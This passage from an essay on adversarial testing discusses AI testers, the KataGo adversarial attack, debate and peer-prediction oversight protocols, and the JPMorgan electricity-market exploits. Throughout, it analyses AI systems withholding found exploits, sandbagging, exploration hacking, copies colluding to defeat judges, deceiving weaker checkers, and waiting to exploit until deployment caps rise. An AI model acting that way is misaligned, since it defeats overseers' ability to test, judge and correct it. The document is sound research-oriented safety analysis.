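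The tests on smart contracts give some idea of how much a gap in capability can mislead an owner without that access. Mythos Preview exploited a contract on which every other model tested had failed eight times. If an owner had tested that contract with one of the weaker models, starting from even odds and assuming that each attempt had an independent 50 percent chance of finding any exploit, eight failures would have lowered the estimated probability of an exploit to 0.4 percent. The arithmetic would have been correct, but 50 percent was far too high for the weaker model.

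Weaker AI testers are still useful. *ProofAgent Harness* (Bousetouane, 2026) describes software that tests AI agents in difficult conversations, in which a simulated user might claim false authority or invent a company policy. Several AI "jurors" with different instructions then score the whole conversation. In tests of agents for customer support, medical triage, privacy and security, and code generation, a small model running on a local computer could find failures in agents built on the best large models. Bousetouane, who is affiliated with the company behind the software, attributes this to the design of the whole process, including traps prepared in advance. In subtle cases, however, the small model's results still needed checking against a large model's. The finding supports using inexpensive testers to raise the lower bound, but it does not show that they would find everything a stronger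 searcher could.

AI testers may also share blind spots. If a model never considers a certain kind of strategy, a thousand clean results from copies of it are little better than one. Testers built by different companies would help to the extent that they miss different things. But models trained on much the same text may not differ enough, and people usually decide what the testers should look for. Barnett and Thiergart point out that AI systems learn from different data than people do, and in different ways, so people may fail to anticipate what an AI system could do and never ask anyone to test for it.

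An exploit that the testers miss is harmless as long as every user misses it too. Users would miss the same exploits if they all had the same model, tools and amount of computing as the testers. But a user with a different model, better supporting software or more patience may find them. GPT-4 Turbo's results on software flaws showed that a change of supporting software alone can let users search much better than testers who had the same model.

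An AI tester might also find an exploit and not report it. Barnett and Thiergart discuss a related problem, in which a model that recognises a test deliberately performs badly to hide what it can do. A tester could have a motive to withhold exploits if copies of it, or its developer, will later use the mechanism. Planted exploits might not reveal this withholding. Suppose a model reports 90 percent of known exploits and withholds every new one. The positive control would give a $q_1$ of 0.9, and the designer would treat three clean campaigns as strong evidence, even though they contained no evidence about new exploits.

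Further training can push a model to use its full ability to find known types of flaw, because people can supply examples. A designer most needs a stronger tester for flaws that people have never identified, but Barnett and Thiergart argue that this training fails for those flaws because there are no examples to train on.

### How a weaker player beat a superhuman Go program

A weaker player can find an exploit that a much stronger one has missed, so searchers are not simply better or worse than one another, as the discussion so far has assumed. An example comes from the board game Go. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (FAR.AI, 2023) describes an experiment on KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. FAR.AI's researchers trained an opponent purely to beat KataGo, using less than 14 percent of the computing power used to train KataGo itself. The opponent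 won 97 percent of its games against a superhuman version of KataGo.

KataGo had learned mainly by playing against itself, in effect a very long test by an equally strong tester. That test missed a weakness that a specialized attacker could find with a fraction of the compute. The same attack also worked against ELF OpenGo and Leela Zero. Timbers and colleagues separately exploited a copy of AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program.

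Letting KataGo examine more positions before each move made it harder to beat, but the researchers could still attack it when it examined up to 10 million positions, far more than it needs for superhuman play. As of March 2023, FAR.AI knew of no machine-learning system for a non-trivial task that had withstood an attack by a well-resourced opponent. It noted that language models had remained exploitable even after extensive training against attacks.

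The Go result is encouraging for testers because it shows that a team with a modest budget can find exploits in a system much stronger than its own by training a searcher against that particular system. The same is true for a mechanism, so a designer who tests only with general-purpose agents will probably miss exploits. But users can train specialists too. KataGo's strength in ordinary games gave its developers no warning of the exploit, and a mechanism that holds up against the strongest available agent might likewise fail against a weaker one trained to attack it.

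The experiment is also relevant to plans to have one AI system check another. FAR.AI calls the checking system a helper and expects stronger systems to be able to exploit it. FAR.AI considers the risk lower when the helper inspects a system only once, because the system cannot learn the helper's weaknesses by trial and error. The risk is much higher when the helper's verdicts are also used as the training reward, because training then rewards the system for misleading the helper whenever that is easier than doing the task well.

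## Debate and peer prediction for AI systems stronger than their judges

A strong AI system may learn to exploit a weaker one that checks it, so some researchers have designed mechanisms for participants that are more capable than their judge. Debate sets two AI systems against each other. Peer prediction rewards each system according to how well its answers help to predict the others' answers. Both have proofs that participants do best by being honest. If real AI systems meet the assumptions of those proofs, the designer does not have to search better than the participants.

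### Two debaters and a weaker judge

In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed training AI systems by debate. In this zero-sum game, one system answers a question that is too hard for a person to judge, and a second system disputes the answer. They narrow the dispute until a person can settle it. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a computer program. The second debater claims that one function returns a wrong value, and the dispute narrows to which version of a library the company runs, which the judge can check without understanding the rest of the program.

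The original analysis gave both debaters unlimited computing power. With realistic limits, a dishonest debater can use an argument with a fatal error that is very hard to locate. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument and report that dishonest debaters could often build one in tests with human debaters and judges.

Suppose a debater claims that a very large number is prime, when it is the product of two large primes. A quick test shows both debaters that the number is not prime, but nobody knows a fast way to find its factors. The dishonest debater divides the possible factors into ten ranges and claims that each range contains none. The opponent has to pick one range to dispute, and the debate continues inside it in the same way. If the opponent can only guess among ten equally likely ranges each time, its chance of having picked a range that contains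 a factor after three rounds is one in 1,000. Both debaters know that the argument is wrong, but the judge will almost certainly check a true claim and side with the dishonest debater.

### Writing out every step

In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) avoid the problem by making the first debater write out an argument that a person could check in full. Their simplest protocol assumes that human judgement never varies.

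1. The first debater writes out every step that leads to its answer.
2. The second debater names a step that it considers wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, asking a person if the step depends on human judgement.

An argument for a wrong answer must contain at least one wrong step, which an honest opponent can find by repeating the work. If every step is right, a dishonest opponent has no error to point out. The honest debater wins even if the dishonest one has unlimited computing power. For an argument of $T$ steps, the honest debater needs computing time roughly proportional to $T\log T$, and the number of human judgements does not grow with $T$.

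A second protocol handles questions on which people disagree, such as whether a study of caffeine and learning has a clear flaw. At each step, the first debater states the probability that a person would answer yes. Each debater then supplies a random number, and the protocol combines the two to select yes with the stated probability and no otherwise. The second debater can stop the debate if it thinks the stated probability is wrong. If it does, the judge asks many people the question and compares their answers with that probability. If nobody stops the debate, its final answer stands. The honest side wins at least three times in five, and repeating the debate and taking the majority result raises that rate.

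This protocol requires that if the probabilities of individual human judgements shift by a small amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most $K$ times as much. The number of human judgements grows with $K^2$. Even when $K$ is 1, the published constants require about 20 million judgements of a disputed step. The proof probably uses more judgements than necessary, but it requires the judge to detect an error of one in 600, which would take around 350,000 judgements by ordinary sampling. The number of judgements is "constant" only in the sense that it does not grow with the length of the argument.

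Writing out every step a person would need to check an argument can also be impossible. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that an argument short enough for an AI system to check may become far too long when expanded this way. Debaters can then explore only part of the argument, which brings the obfuscation problem back.

### Estimating where an error might be

In their 2025 paper, Brown-Cohen and colleagues change the second debater's task from finding the error to estimating how likely each part of the argument is to be true. The first debater, the prover, answers a yes-or-no question. The second, the estimator, states the probability that the true answer is yes. The prover receives a small reward that is larger when this probability favours its own answer.

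1. The prover declares the estimator's latest probability too high, too low or about right.
2. The prover breaks the disputed claim into a fixed number of subclaims.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every combination of true and false subclaims.
4. A program draws one combination with those probabilities and works out whether it makes the disputed claim true. The prover gains if the result differs from the estimator's earlier probability in the direction it declared, and loses if it differs in the other direction.
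5. The prover picks one subclaim for the next round.

In the last round, human judgement replaces the estimator's probabilities. The two debaters' payoffs always sum to zero, and the stakes rise each round.

Suppose a dishonest prover offers ten subclaims, one of which is false, and neither debater can tell which. The estimator can answer that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This answer correctly implies that the whole argument is false, while giving each subclaim a 90 percent chance of being true. If the prover picks a subclaim and declares that 90 percent is too low, it gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 once in ten, so on average it gains nothing from the obfuscated argument.

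The same tactic can defeat a true argument. Suppose all ten subclaims are true and the conclusion depends on every one. A dishonest estimator can claim that exactly one is false and give each a 0.9 probability of being true. The prover can then expose an error of only 0.1 on any subclaim, even though the estimator was completely wrong about the conclusion.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require arguments to be stable. An argument is $\rho$-stable if errors of at most $\epsilon$ in the probability of each subclaim can change the probability of the conclusion by at most $\rho\epsilon$. In the example with ten necessary subclaims, $\rho$ is 10. If two thirds of studies find a drug effective, $\rho$ is about 4 for the claim that most do, regardless of the number of studies. To overturn that conclusion, the estimator would have to assign low probabilities to a quarter of the favourable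 findings.

If an argument is less stable than the protocol allows for, an honest prover can lose and the protocol may reject a true answer. The protection against false answers does not depend on stability. An operator can set a higher $\rho$ to admit less stable arguments, but the number of debates needed to get a useful training signal grows roughly as $\rho^d$, where $d$ is the number of levels of subclaims. With three levels, it is about 64 debates if $\rho$ is 4 and about 1,000 if $\rho$ is 10. An opponent who picked one of ten subclaims at random at each level would also need about 1,000.

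The theorem has two parts. If the prover can answer every subclaim and has a stable argument, honesty earns it at least $1/\rho^{d+1}$ on average, even against an estimator with unlimited computing power. And for every prover, honest or not, there is an estimator that limits the prover's average payoff to

$$\frac{\Pr[\text{the prover's answer is correct}]}{\rho^{d+1}} + \eta,$$

where $\eta$ is a margin that the estimator can shrink by computing more. A prover that is right on 60 percent of questions can therefore earn little more than 60 percent of what an honest one would.

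The estimator needs on the order of $q\,2^{3q}\,n\,d^2/\eta^2$ operations, where $q$ is the number of subclaims per round and $n$ is the length of the question. Each operation may involve running the prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the two sides' computing needs as comparable because the formula does not depend on how much computing the prover uses. But with three subclaims per round, three levels and a $\rho$ of 3, guaranteeing that the prover is right more than 90 percent of the time takes over 200 billion operations, before multiplying by $n$ and an unstated constant. A much smaller estimator may work in practice, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

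The proof constructs the estimator through repeated corrections that each use the true answers, so nobody can run the construction on questions that are too hard to judge. Training must instead find the estimator by reaching an equilibrium in which the prover commits to a strategy, the estimator makes nearly the best reply, and the prover cannot do much better by committing to a different strategy. Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each update to the prover.

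They also point out that a trainer can judge success by the prover's payoff, because a prover that often gives wrong answers earns less than an honest one. This holds only if the estimator's reply is close to the best one, since a dishonest prover can earn a high payoff against a badly trained estimator. The certificate for honest play thus depends on how well the estimator searches, and a better estimator might have exposed lies that this one missed.

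Proofs can also contain mistakes. An earlier version of the 2025 paper defined stability in a way that made its main theorem false, and three of the co-authors found and fixed the error. For the 2023 protocol with varying human judgements, Brown-Cohen and colleagues wrote a slightly different version of the proof in Lean 4, a language that lets a computer check each step.

### What a safety case would still have to measure

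A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) at the UK government's AI Security Institute work out which premises such an argument would need if it relied on debate. They consider an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage it, for example by reporting false results. Proofs support only some of the premises.

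| Premise | Support that the sketch offers |
|---|---|
| Debaters with realistic computing power can reach an equilibrium | A proof |
| Debate gives nearly the same answers as examining every possible argument | A proof, for a protocol that defeats obfuscated arguments |
| Training finds the right equilibrium | Flattening training results and theorems about simpler games |
| The debaters do not avoid strategies that would earn more | Early research ideas |
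| Human judgement, or a model imitating it, has little systematic error | Trial debates and comparisons with known answers |
| Small errors in probability do not change the conclusion | None yet |
| The agent stays honest in use | Continued debate and retraining |
| A few errors do little harm | Limits on what the agent can do |

The fourth premise concerns exploration hacking, in which a model avoids trying certain strategies so that training will not reinforce them. A debater might never use a good counterargument that it does not want people to learn about. Buhl and colleagues do not know how to rule this out. They suggest, among other things, holding the prover fixed, training the estimator further and checking whether the prover's payoff falls. This test is an adversarial search, so finding no fall would be weak evidence if the estimator were also avoiding some strategies.

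Evidence that debate helps judges is mixed. According to Buhl and colleagues, debate has improved judges' accuracy when the debaters had information the judge lacked, but not when they had little or no such advantage. Trial debates on mathematics may also be weak evidence of how debate works on questions whose answers nobody can check, and debaters could exploit a bias all the human judges share.

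The sketch partly compensates for this uncertainty by restricting the agent. The agent works in a data centre with no outside connection, perhaps for 12 hours at a time, before the operators reset the system. They also submit its actions to debate and keep retraining it. These measures resemble conservative restriction and monitoring, and they matter because the argument allows for some wrong answers. Buhl and colleagues do not extend the argument to settings where a single error could be disastrous, and they do not think anyone can yet make a strong safety case from the sketch.

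*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases for departing from practice in established safety-critical industries. Those industries use a safety case to guide decisions throughout a system's life, whereas alignment safety cases mostly justify a finished system at deployment. Following industry practice for debate would mean identifying the harm a false answer could do before choosing the protocol and the agent's permissions.

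### Paying for answers that predict other answers

Peer prediction does not need a judge who can settle even a small part of a question. Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, apply it to language models. A separate model, here called the predictor, estimates how likely one participant is to give a particular answer, first without seeing another participant's answer and then after seeing it. If $A_s$ is the answer being scored and $A_t$ the answer to be predicted, the score is

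$$\log \Pr(A_t\mid A_s) - \log \Pr(A_t).$$

Each participant's score combines the results for the other participants. A logarithmic scoring rule gives the predictor a reason to state its probabilities honestly.

Suppose two reviewers check mathematical proofs. Each finds half of them sound, and they agree 80 percent of the time. Each reviewer's score is the base-2 logarithm of the factor by which one report changes the probability of the other. When the reports match, that probability rises from 0.5 to 0.8, and each reviewer scores 0.68. When the reports differ, it falls from 0.5 to 0.2, and each scores −1.32. Two honest reviewers therefore average 0.28 each. If only one is honest, the other averages −0.92 by reversing its reports, or −0.32 by always reporting "sound" without reading the proof.

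Honesty is therefore an equilibrium, but it is not the only one. The reviewers can also change their behaviour together.

| What both reviewers do | Average score if the predictor knows | Average score if the predictor assumes honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Report honestly | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Always report "sound" | 0 | 0.68 |
| Reverse every report | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Report "sound" if the proof runs over a page, as half of them do | 1.00 | 0.68 |

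Always reporting "sound" is an uninformative equilibrium. Under a simpler rule that rewarded agreement, it would score higher than honest reporting. Subtracting the original probability removes that reward, provided that the predictor accounts for the reviewers' strategy.

Qiu and colleagues prove that no equilibrium gives a higher reward than the honest one if all participants start with the same beliefs about how answers relate. As the table shows, reversed reports can receive the same reward. Judging proofs by their length gives a higher reward than honest reporting. This does not contradict the theorem, which assumes that each report depends only on the participant's own honest answer. Two copies of a model that read the same question share many irrelevant facts like proof length.

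A second theorem allows for different starting beliefs and shows that no participant can expect to gain more than a small amount $\epsilon$ by being the only one to lie, if there are enough participants and predictors drawn from the same population. The number required depends on how many answers are possible. For questions with four possible answers, the formula requires 720 participants and as many predictors if $\epsilon$ is 0.1, the required confidence is 95 percent and the constants that measure differences in belief add up to 1. Under the same assumptions, free text of up to about 1,000 characters requires almost 800,000 of each. The experiments used a handful of participants and often a single predictor, so this theorem does not certify their results.

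### Small predictors and large participants

Qiu and colleagues tested the method on 37,079 questions from 85 fields, using the correct answers only to measure the results. In their training experiment, the participants were four copies of Llama-3.1-8B, one of which was instructed to deceive. The predictor was SmolLM-135M, which has about one sixtieth as many parameters. They first trained a model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which made it less accurate. They then trained it on 120,000 pairs of answers to prefer the one with the higher peer-prediction score.

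This recovered most of the lost accuracy. It also worked better than training on the verdicts of a direct judge, a model that rates each answer, even when that judge had 7 billion parameters. But the trained model learned from a fixed set of answers and could not try new ones to see how they scored. The experiment therefore shows that training on the score can teach a model honesty, but it did not test whether the score would withstand a model searching for ways to exploit it.

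In detection tests, judges that evaluated answers directly did worse than chance against deceptive models five to 20 times their size, while peer prediction worked well even when the gap was more than 100 times. Qiu and colleagues explain this by comparing the predictor to a juror. A juror who cannot work out the answer must rely on the witness more than one who can, so a misleading witness does more damage to the juror's prediction and earns a lower score.

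Another comparison measured the correlation between the scores and the correctness of answers from models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match, but scores of this kind can't come close to that when each answer is either right or wrong.

| Parameters in the predictor or judge | Correlation using peer prediction | Correlation using a direct judge |
|---|---|---|
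| 135 million | 0.099 | 0.035 |
| 360 million | 0.098 | −0.014 |
| 0.5 billion | 0.195 | −0.024 |
| 1 billion | 0.046 | 0.120 |
| 3 billion | −0.042 | 0.185 |
| 7 billion | −0.160 | 0.238 |

With the largest predictors, peer prediction tended to favour wrong answers. The largest direct judge gave the best result, so an operator who has a trustworthy judge about as strong as the participants should probably use it.

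Predictor size does not fully explain the results, however. When one copy of Qwen2.5-7B was honest and another deceptive, a predictor with 360 million parameters gave the honest copy the higher score on 78.5 percent of questions. That share fell to 44.3 percent with a 3-billion-parameter predictor but was 74.1 percent with a 7-billion-parameter one. The correlation between average score and accuracy also varied by subject. It was 0.80 in mathematics, 0.02 in the humanities and −0.56 in general knowledge, where higher scores tended to go with lower accuracy. An operator would have to test a particular predictor on questions with known answers and hope that the result carried over to harder ones.

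The theory does not fully explain why the method detects deception when there are only two participants. By Bayes' rule, two answers raise each other's probability by the same factor, so the formula would give both participants the same score if the predictor's probabilities were consistent. The differences in their scores must come from something else, such as the sample answers the predictor sees beforehand or inconsistencies in its probabilities. A participant that understood the source might be able to exploit it.

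### Copies of one model

Both mechanisms weaken if participants coordinate, which copies of one model may do without exchanging messages. Qiu and colleagues' theorems cover only a participant that lies alone. In a test with four copies of Llama-3.1-8B and a 7-billion-parameter predictor, a single deceptive copy scored lower than the honest ones, but two or three deceptive copies scored higher.

A predictor with 360 million parameters resisted deception better. On average, a copy lowered its own score by switching to deception, whatever the mix of honest and deceptive copies. But when three copies were deceptive, comparing their actual scores with those of the honest copies gave mixed results. The deceptive copies were instructed to give false but convincing answers. Copies that deliberately coordinated to raise their scores would be a harder test.

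Using models from different developers helps. Qiu and colleagues still found that small predictors worked well with three model families, each with an honest and a deceptive version. But if an agent can enter unlimited copies of itself, it can become the majority, much as a bidder can gain by entering an auction under several names. Even honest copies can share a mistake, and peer prediction then rewards them for repeating it.

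The 2023 debate guarantee holds if at least one debater is honest, but two dishonest debaters can defeat it by not objecting to each other. Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose that after training, the operator should trust the first debater's answer, without consulting a person, unless the second objects. If both debaters are copies of a model whose goal is to get flawed code approved, the second can let the code through by staying silent. The protocol also relies on questioning separate copies that cannot communicate. Deleting earlier messages prevents communication, but copies that reason alike can still coordinate.

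As with zero-sum scoring of forecasters, an outside interest can make collusion worthwhile. In prover-estimator debate with three levels and a $\rho$ of 3, an estimator that accepts a false answer can lose as little as $1/81$, or about 0.012, while up to 1 is at stake in the final round. If the prover then declares every estimate about right, there are no further rewards or penalties, and the human judge's answer has no effect. Training should discourage this by rewarding estimators that expose the prover, but it can do so only if the estimator sometimes tries, which exploration hacking by both copies would prevent.

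Buhl and colleagues expect a model to imitate human judges during much of the training, and warn that it might misrepresent them by colluding with the system it judges. They would test whether the model is capable of such deception, but an argument that it is incapable may not hold for more capable models.

Another approach is to use a single prover. Brown-Cohen and colleagues chose competing debaters because the main theorems about single provers fail when a computation depends on human judgements that nobody can write down as a formula. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) extends some single-prover methods to such computations. A single prover has no opponent to collude with, but it could still collude with a model that stands in for the human judge.

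## Electricity markets run under caps and monitoring

The safety case for debate relies partly on restricting the AI agent and continuing to check its work, because the proofs leave room for error. Regulators of American electricity markets have used similar measures for years. The Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which oversees wholesale power markets, assumes that traders will find ways to profit that nobody foresaw. In its *Order Approving Stipulation and Consent Agreement* (2013), FERC repeated its 2006 view that no list of forbidden practices could be complete. The markets therefore have limits on bids, monitors who look for suspicious trading, and a procedure for changing the rules within days.

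The 2013 order settled a case against JPMorgan, which controlled power plants in California and Michigan. FERC's enforcement staff identified 12 bidding strategies that the bank used between September 2010 and November 2012 to seek payments far above market prices. JPMorgan agreed with the facts in the settlement but neither admitted nor denied breaking the law.

### A payment for plants that run at a loss

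The California Independent System Operator (CAISO) runs one electricity market a day before delivery and another shortly before it. Most plants can't run below a certain output, and running at that minimum costs money even when the market price is low. If CAISO schedules a plant and the plant's market revenue doesn't cover the costs in its bid, CAISO pays the difference. CAISO's *Tariff Revision and Request for Expedited Treatment* (2011) explains that without this "make-whole" payment, owners would probably add their fixed costs to their energy bids. The market price would then no longer reflect the cost of producing a little more energy.

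CAISO let power plant owners claim up to twice the estimated cost of running at minimum output. JPMorgan had two old gas-fired units at Huntington Beach that cost about $45 per megawatt-hour to run at that level, while market prices averaged $30 to $35. The units rarely ran, and they lost money for the first eight months of 2010. In September JPMorgan began a new strategy.

As a simplified example, suppose a plant produces at least 100 and at most 400 megawatt-hours an hour, the market price is $30 a megawatt-hour, and the owner claims $90 for each of the first 100.

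1. The day before, the owner offers to pay CAISO $30 for every megawatt-hour it takes above the minimum. This makes the plant look cheap overall, so CAISO's software schedules all 400 and pays the market price, or $12,000.
2. On the day, the owner bids slightly above the market price to buy back the 300 megawatt-hours above the minimum. This costs $9,000, and the plant runs at its minimum.
3. CAISO calculates the make-whole payment, counting revenue only in proportion to the energy the plant delivered.

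The proportion came from a formula, which FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions* (2011) illustrates with the same plant size:

$$\frac{\text{delivered} - \text{minimum}}{\text{scheduled} - \text{minimum}} = \frac{100-100}{400-100} = 0.$$

CAISO multiplied the plant's revenue by zero, so it paid the full $9,000 the owner had claimed. The owner also kept the $3,000 left over from the first two steps. In total, it received $12,000 for electricity that cost $4,500 to produce and was worth $3,000 on the market.

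If CAISO had counted the $3,000, it would have paid only $6,000. The zero also erased the owner's offer to pay $30 for each of the other 300 megawatt-hours, or $9,000 in total. Counting that offer would have reduced the claimed costs to nothing.

On 22 September 2010, one Huntington Beach unit lost $34,605 at market prices but received a make-whole payment of $159,987. Over six months, the two units lost $7.6 million at market prices and collected $34.6 million in make-whole payments.

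CAISO introduced this flaw while fixing a problem it had found in testing. Its tests and simulations before the market opened in April 2009 had shown that counting revenue from all scheduled energy could leave some honest plants underpaid, so it decided to count only revenue from delivered energy. Evidently nobody tested the new rule on an owner who would schedule energy without intending to deliver it. JPMorgan began to use the flaw 17 months after the market opened.

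### From detection to the next strategy

CAISO noticed the problem in January 2011 because make-whole payments to all plants had reached $16 million in December, after previously varying between $5 million and $11 million a month. JPMorgan received $24 million of these payments from September to December by its own figures, an average of $6 million a month. The strategy could run for several months without attracting attention because the normal total was large and variable.

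CAISO proposed a correction in March. FERC usually requires 60 days' notice of a rule change, but it waived the requirement for this correction and the later ones, so each took effect within days.

| What JPMorgan was doing | CAISO proposed a fix | The fix took effect | FERC approved it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collecting make-whole payments on top of market revenue, from September 2010 | 21 March 2011 | 26 March 2011 | 4 May 2011 |
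| Bidding low before midnight and high after it, from April 2011 | 22 June 2011 | 23 June 2011 | 19 August 2011 |
| Raising bids when CAISO needed a plant for reliability, in 2012 | 28 August 2012 | 29 August 2012 | 26 October 2012 |

The first exploit lasted 199 days, and CAISO proposed the fix only five days before it ended, so faster approval would have saved very little. Most of the loss came before CAISO noticed the payments, and much of the rest came while it worked out their cause and wrote a new rule.

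The second strategy began within days of the first fix. CAISO's software scheduled each day separately. JPMorgan offered to pay CAISO to take its power late in the evening, so the software scheduled JPMorgan's plants at high output until midnight. JPMorgan then bid $999 per megawatt-hour for the first two hours of the next day. A large plant cannot cut its output at once, so CAISO had to take the power while output fell, and paid the $999 bid when the market price was about $12. JPMorgan's plants received about $26 million in make-whole payments between 1 April and 18 June.

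JPMorgan also offered reserve services at $1 and then bid so high for energy that CAISO turned the plants down too far to provide the reserves. CAISO's staff had to order the plants back up by hand, again at $999. According to FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Order of Non-Public, Formal Investigation* (2011), CAISO attributed $3.6 million in costs to such orders during a total of 24 hours over five days.

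Under the June fix, CAISO counted negative bids in full and stopped covering certain losses while plants changed their output. CAISO checked the second change against payments from 2010, before anyone used the midnight strategy, and found that nine units would have lost $88,000 in total. The fix therefore did little harm to honest owners. But it was narrow and, like the patched regulations in SocioHack, blocked one plan while leaving room for others. Some market participants had asked for a broader redesign, but CAISO replied that it saw no fundamental flaw.

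JPMorgan bid its plants at cost from July 2011 to February 2012 while it assessed other strategies, and then went back to using such strategies. Some of its units had to run for at least 24 hours once started. JPMorgan offered to run one of these units for one hour at any price, and CAISO's software then kept it on for the other 23 hours at twice the unit's estimated cost. JPMorgan began ten of the 12 strategies while FERC's enforcement staff were investigating.

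Some attempts failed. In the Midwest, JPMorgan lost $139,000 in a day when the market operator blocked the make-whole payments it sought. Another attempt would have earned about $2.5 million for $123,000 worth of gas if an operator had not intervened manually. Failed attempts can cost users more than they cost testers, but here the losses were very small compared with the gains from successful attempts.

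### What JPMorgan paid back

In July 2013 JPMorgan agreed to pay a $285 million penalty and give up $125 million in alleged unjust profits and interest, of which $124 million went to electricity customers in California. FERC had also allowed CAISO to recalculate payments made under the original formula. Troutman Energy Report's *FERC Grants CAISO's Request for Declaratory Order* (2013) put the expected recovery from all sellers at $52 million. About $35 million of that had gone to JPMorgan, according to a CAISO statement in Electricity Forum's *ISO declares FERC-ordered settlement with JPMorgan vindication for California ratepayers*.

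Monitoring probably prevented a much larger loss. In October 2010 JPMorgan's traders circulated an optimistic projection that similar bids could earn between $1.5 billion and $2.0 billion through 2018. CAISO also says its rules saved $227 million in 2012, almost all of it on JPMorgan's units, by paying market rates instead of bid prices to plants needed for reliability.

The penalty adds some deterrence. A trader who expects to gain $125 million, and to pay $410 million if caught, loses money on average once the chance of being caught exceeds about 30 percent. But this deterrence works only if somebody fears the penalty and can pay it.

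California's experience in 2000 and 2001 was much worse. FERC ordered an investigation of high power prices on 26 July 2000, and its staff reported on 1 November (Federal Register, 2000). To set refunds, FERC had to recalculate the market price and let sellers show that the new price would not cover their costs. It was still deciding claims about the summer of 2000 more than 14 years later, in *Opinion No. 536* (2014). Congress gave FERC broad powers against manipulation only in 2005, partly in response to trading schemes by the energy company Enron. JPMorgan's make-whole payments were easier to reverse because CAISO knew who had received them and under which formula.

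### How caps and monitoring limit a loss

Staged deployment applies the same approach to a new mechanism. The operator begins with a low cap on what anyone can gain and raises it if no problems appear. If an exploit can take at most $c$ a day and the operator stops it after $T$ days, the loss is at most

$$c\,T.$$

The bound holds even if the testers did not know the exploit existed. JPMorgan's plants received an average of about $330,000 a day in make-whole payments under the midnight strategy. If CAISO had stopped the strategy within a week, the plants would have received about $2.3 million instead of $26 million.

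A cap on one kind of payment may leave another uncapped. By 2012 CAISO could sometimes limit what it paid a plant it had ordered to run for reliability, but it still paid the plant's own bid for energy produced while the plant ramped up or down. FERC's *Order Accepting Tariff Revisions and Ordering a Non-Public Formal Investigation* (2012) cites CAISO's estimate that capping those payments too would have saved $6.3 million in two and a half months.

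The bound also covers only one exploit. If users find $k$ exploits one after another, losses can reach $k\,c\,T$. A participant that has a new strategy ready each time the operator fixes the last one can keep collecting close to $c$ a day indefinitely.

The operator must be able to see the harm. CAISO could see its monthly payments rise, but some harm does not appear in market data. In April 2026 FERC penalised American Efficient for collecting millions of dollars for an energy-saving project that, according to FERC's *Orders to Show Cause Proceedings*, did not reduce energy use. The bids and payments alone would not have shown whether anyone had saved electricity.

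Somebody must also be able to reverse the harm, or the cap must limit it to a level the operator can accept. FERC could order JPMorgan to return money, whereas a thief who empties a contract on a blockchain can usually keep the funds. Returning JPMorgan's profits still did not reverse all the harm. FERC's staff concluded that the bids had displaced other power plants and changed prices across the market. CAISO also said that avoiding the expensive manual orders had made the grid less reliable, which raises the risk of blackouts that a refund cannot reverse.

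Recovering money can take years even when the law allows it. A&O Shearman's *Energy Company Settles Long-Running Dispute With FERC After Jarkesy Decision* (2025) describes a manipulation case that began in 2016 and ended in January 2025. By then a Supreme Court decision had strengthened the company's argument that FERC's use of its own judges was unconstitutional.

### Why an exploiter might wait

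Staged deployment works best if users exploit a flaw as soon as they find it, but a patient user may do better by waiting for the cap to rise.

Suppose a mechanism caps a user's gains at 1, 10 and 100 in its three stages, and an exploit will work only once before the operator fixes it. Each stage of delay reduces the value of a gain to the user by 10%. Using the exploit in the first stage earns 1. Waiting for the second is worth $0.9 \times 10 = 9$, and waiting for the third is worth $0.9^2 \times 100 = 81$. A user who knows about the exploit at the start will therefore behave honestly for two stages and use it in the third.

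The operator learns little from a first stage without incidents in this case, because a patient user would behave the same way whether or not it had an exploit. In the terms used for test campaigns, the likelihood ratio is close to one. If the operator raises the cap because nothing has happened, a user with an exploit gets the higher cap it was waiting for.

Competition can make waiting less attractive. Let $r$ be the probability that a rival uses the exploit during a stage, after which the operator fixes it. If the cap grows by a factor of $g$, waiting one more stage multiplies the user's expected gain by

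$$0.9\,g\,(1-r).$$

With tenfold increases, this is below 1 only if $r$ exceeds 8/9. A user who thinks there is an 80 percent chance of losing the exploit at each stage should still wait, because waiting two stages is worth $81 \times 0.2^2$, or 3.24.

Such a high probability requires surprisingly many rivals. Suppose several users know the exploit, and those who use it in the same stage are equally likely to be first. With five users, waiting for the last stage is worth 81/5, or 16.2, to each. A user that acted alone in the second stage would get only 9, so all five can keep waiting. With ten users, waiting is worth 8.1, so each would rather act in the second stage. But if all ten act then, each can expect only 0.9 and would do better to take 1 in the first stage.

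The operator can also raise the cap more slowly. Without rivals, waiting is unprofitable if each step multiplies the cap by less than 1/0.9, or about 1.11. At 10 percent per step, raising the cap from 1 to 100 takes 49 steps, which is more than four years if each lasts a month. With some competition, the cap can rise much faster. If $r$ is one half, the operator can double the cap at each step and pass 100 after seven steps.

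These smaller increases work only if the user discounts the future. For an agent that values a later gain as much as an immediate one, the 0.9 becomes 1, and it gains more by waiting whenever the cap will rise and no rival is likely to act first. An AI agent could be this patient, since it has no living expenses to cover while it waits. But an agent that expects its developer to replace it before the last stage has a reason to act sooner, unless it cares about what its successor will gain.

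An exploit bounty could expose the problem earlier. A patient user with no rivals would report the exploit in the first stage only for a bounty of at least 81, even though the cap in that stage is only 1. A smaller bounty may still help by attracting other searchers, which makes waiting riskier.

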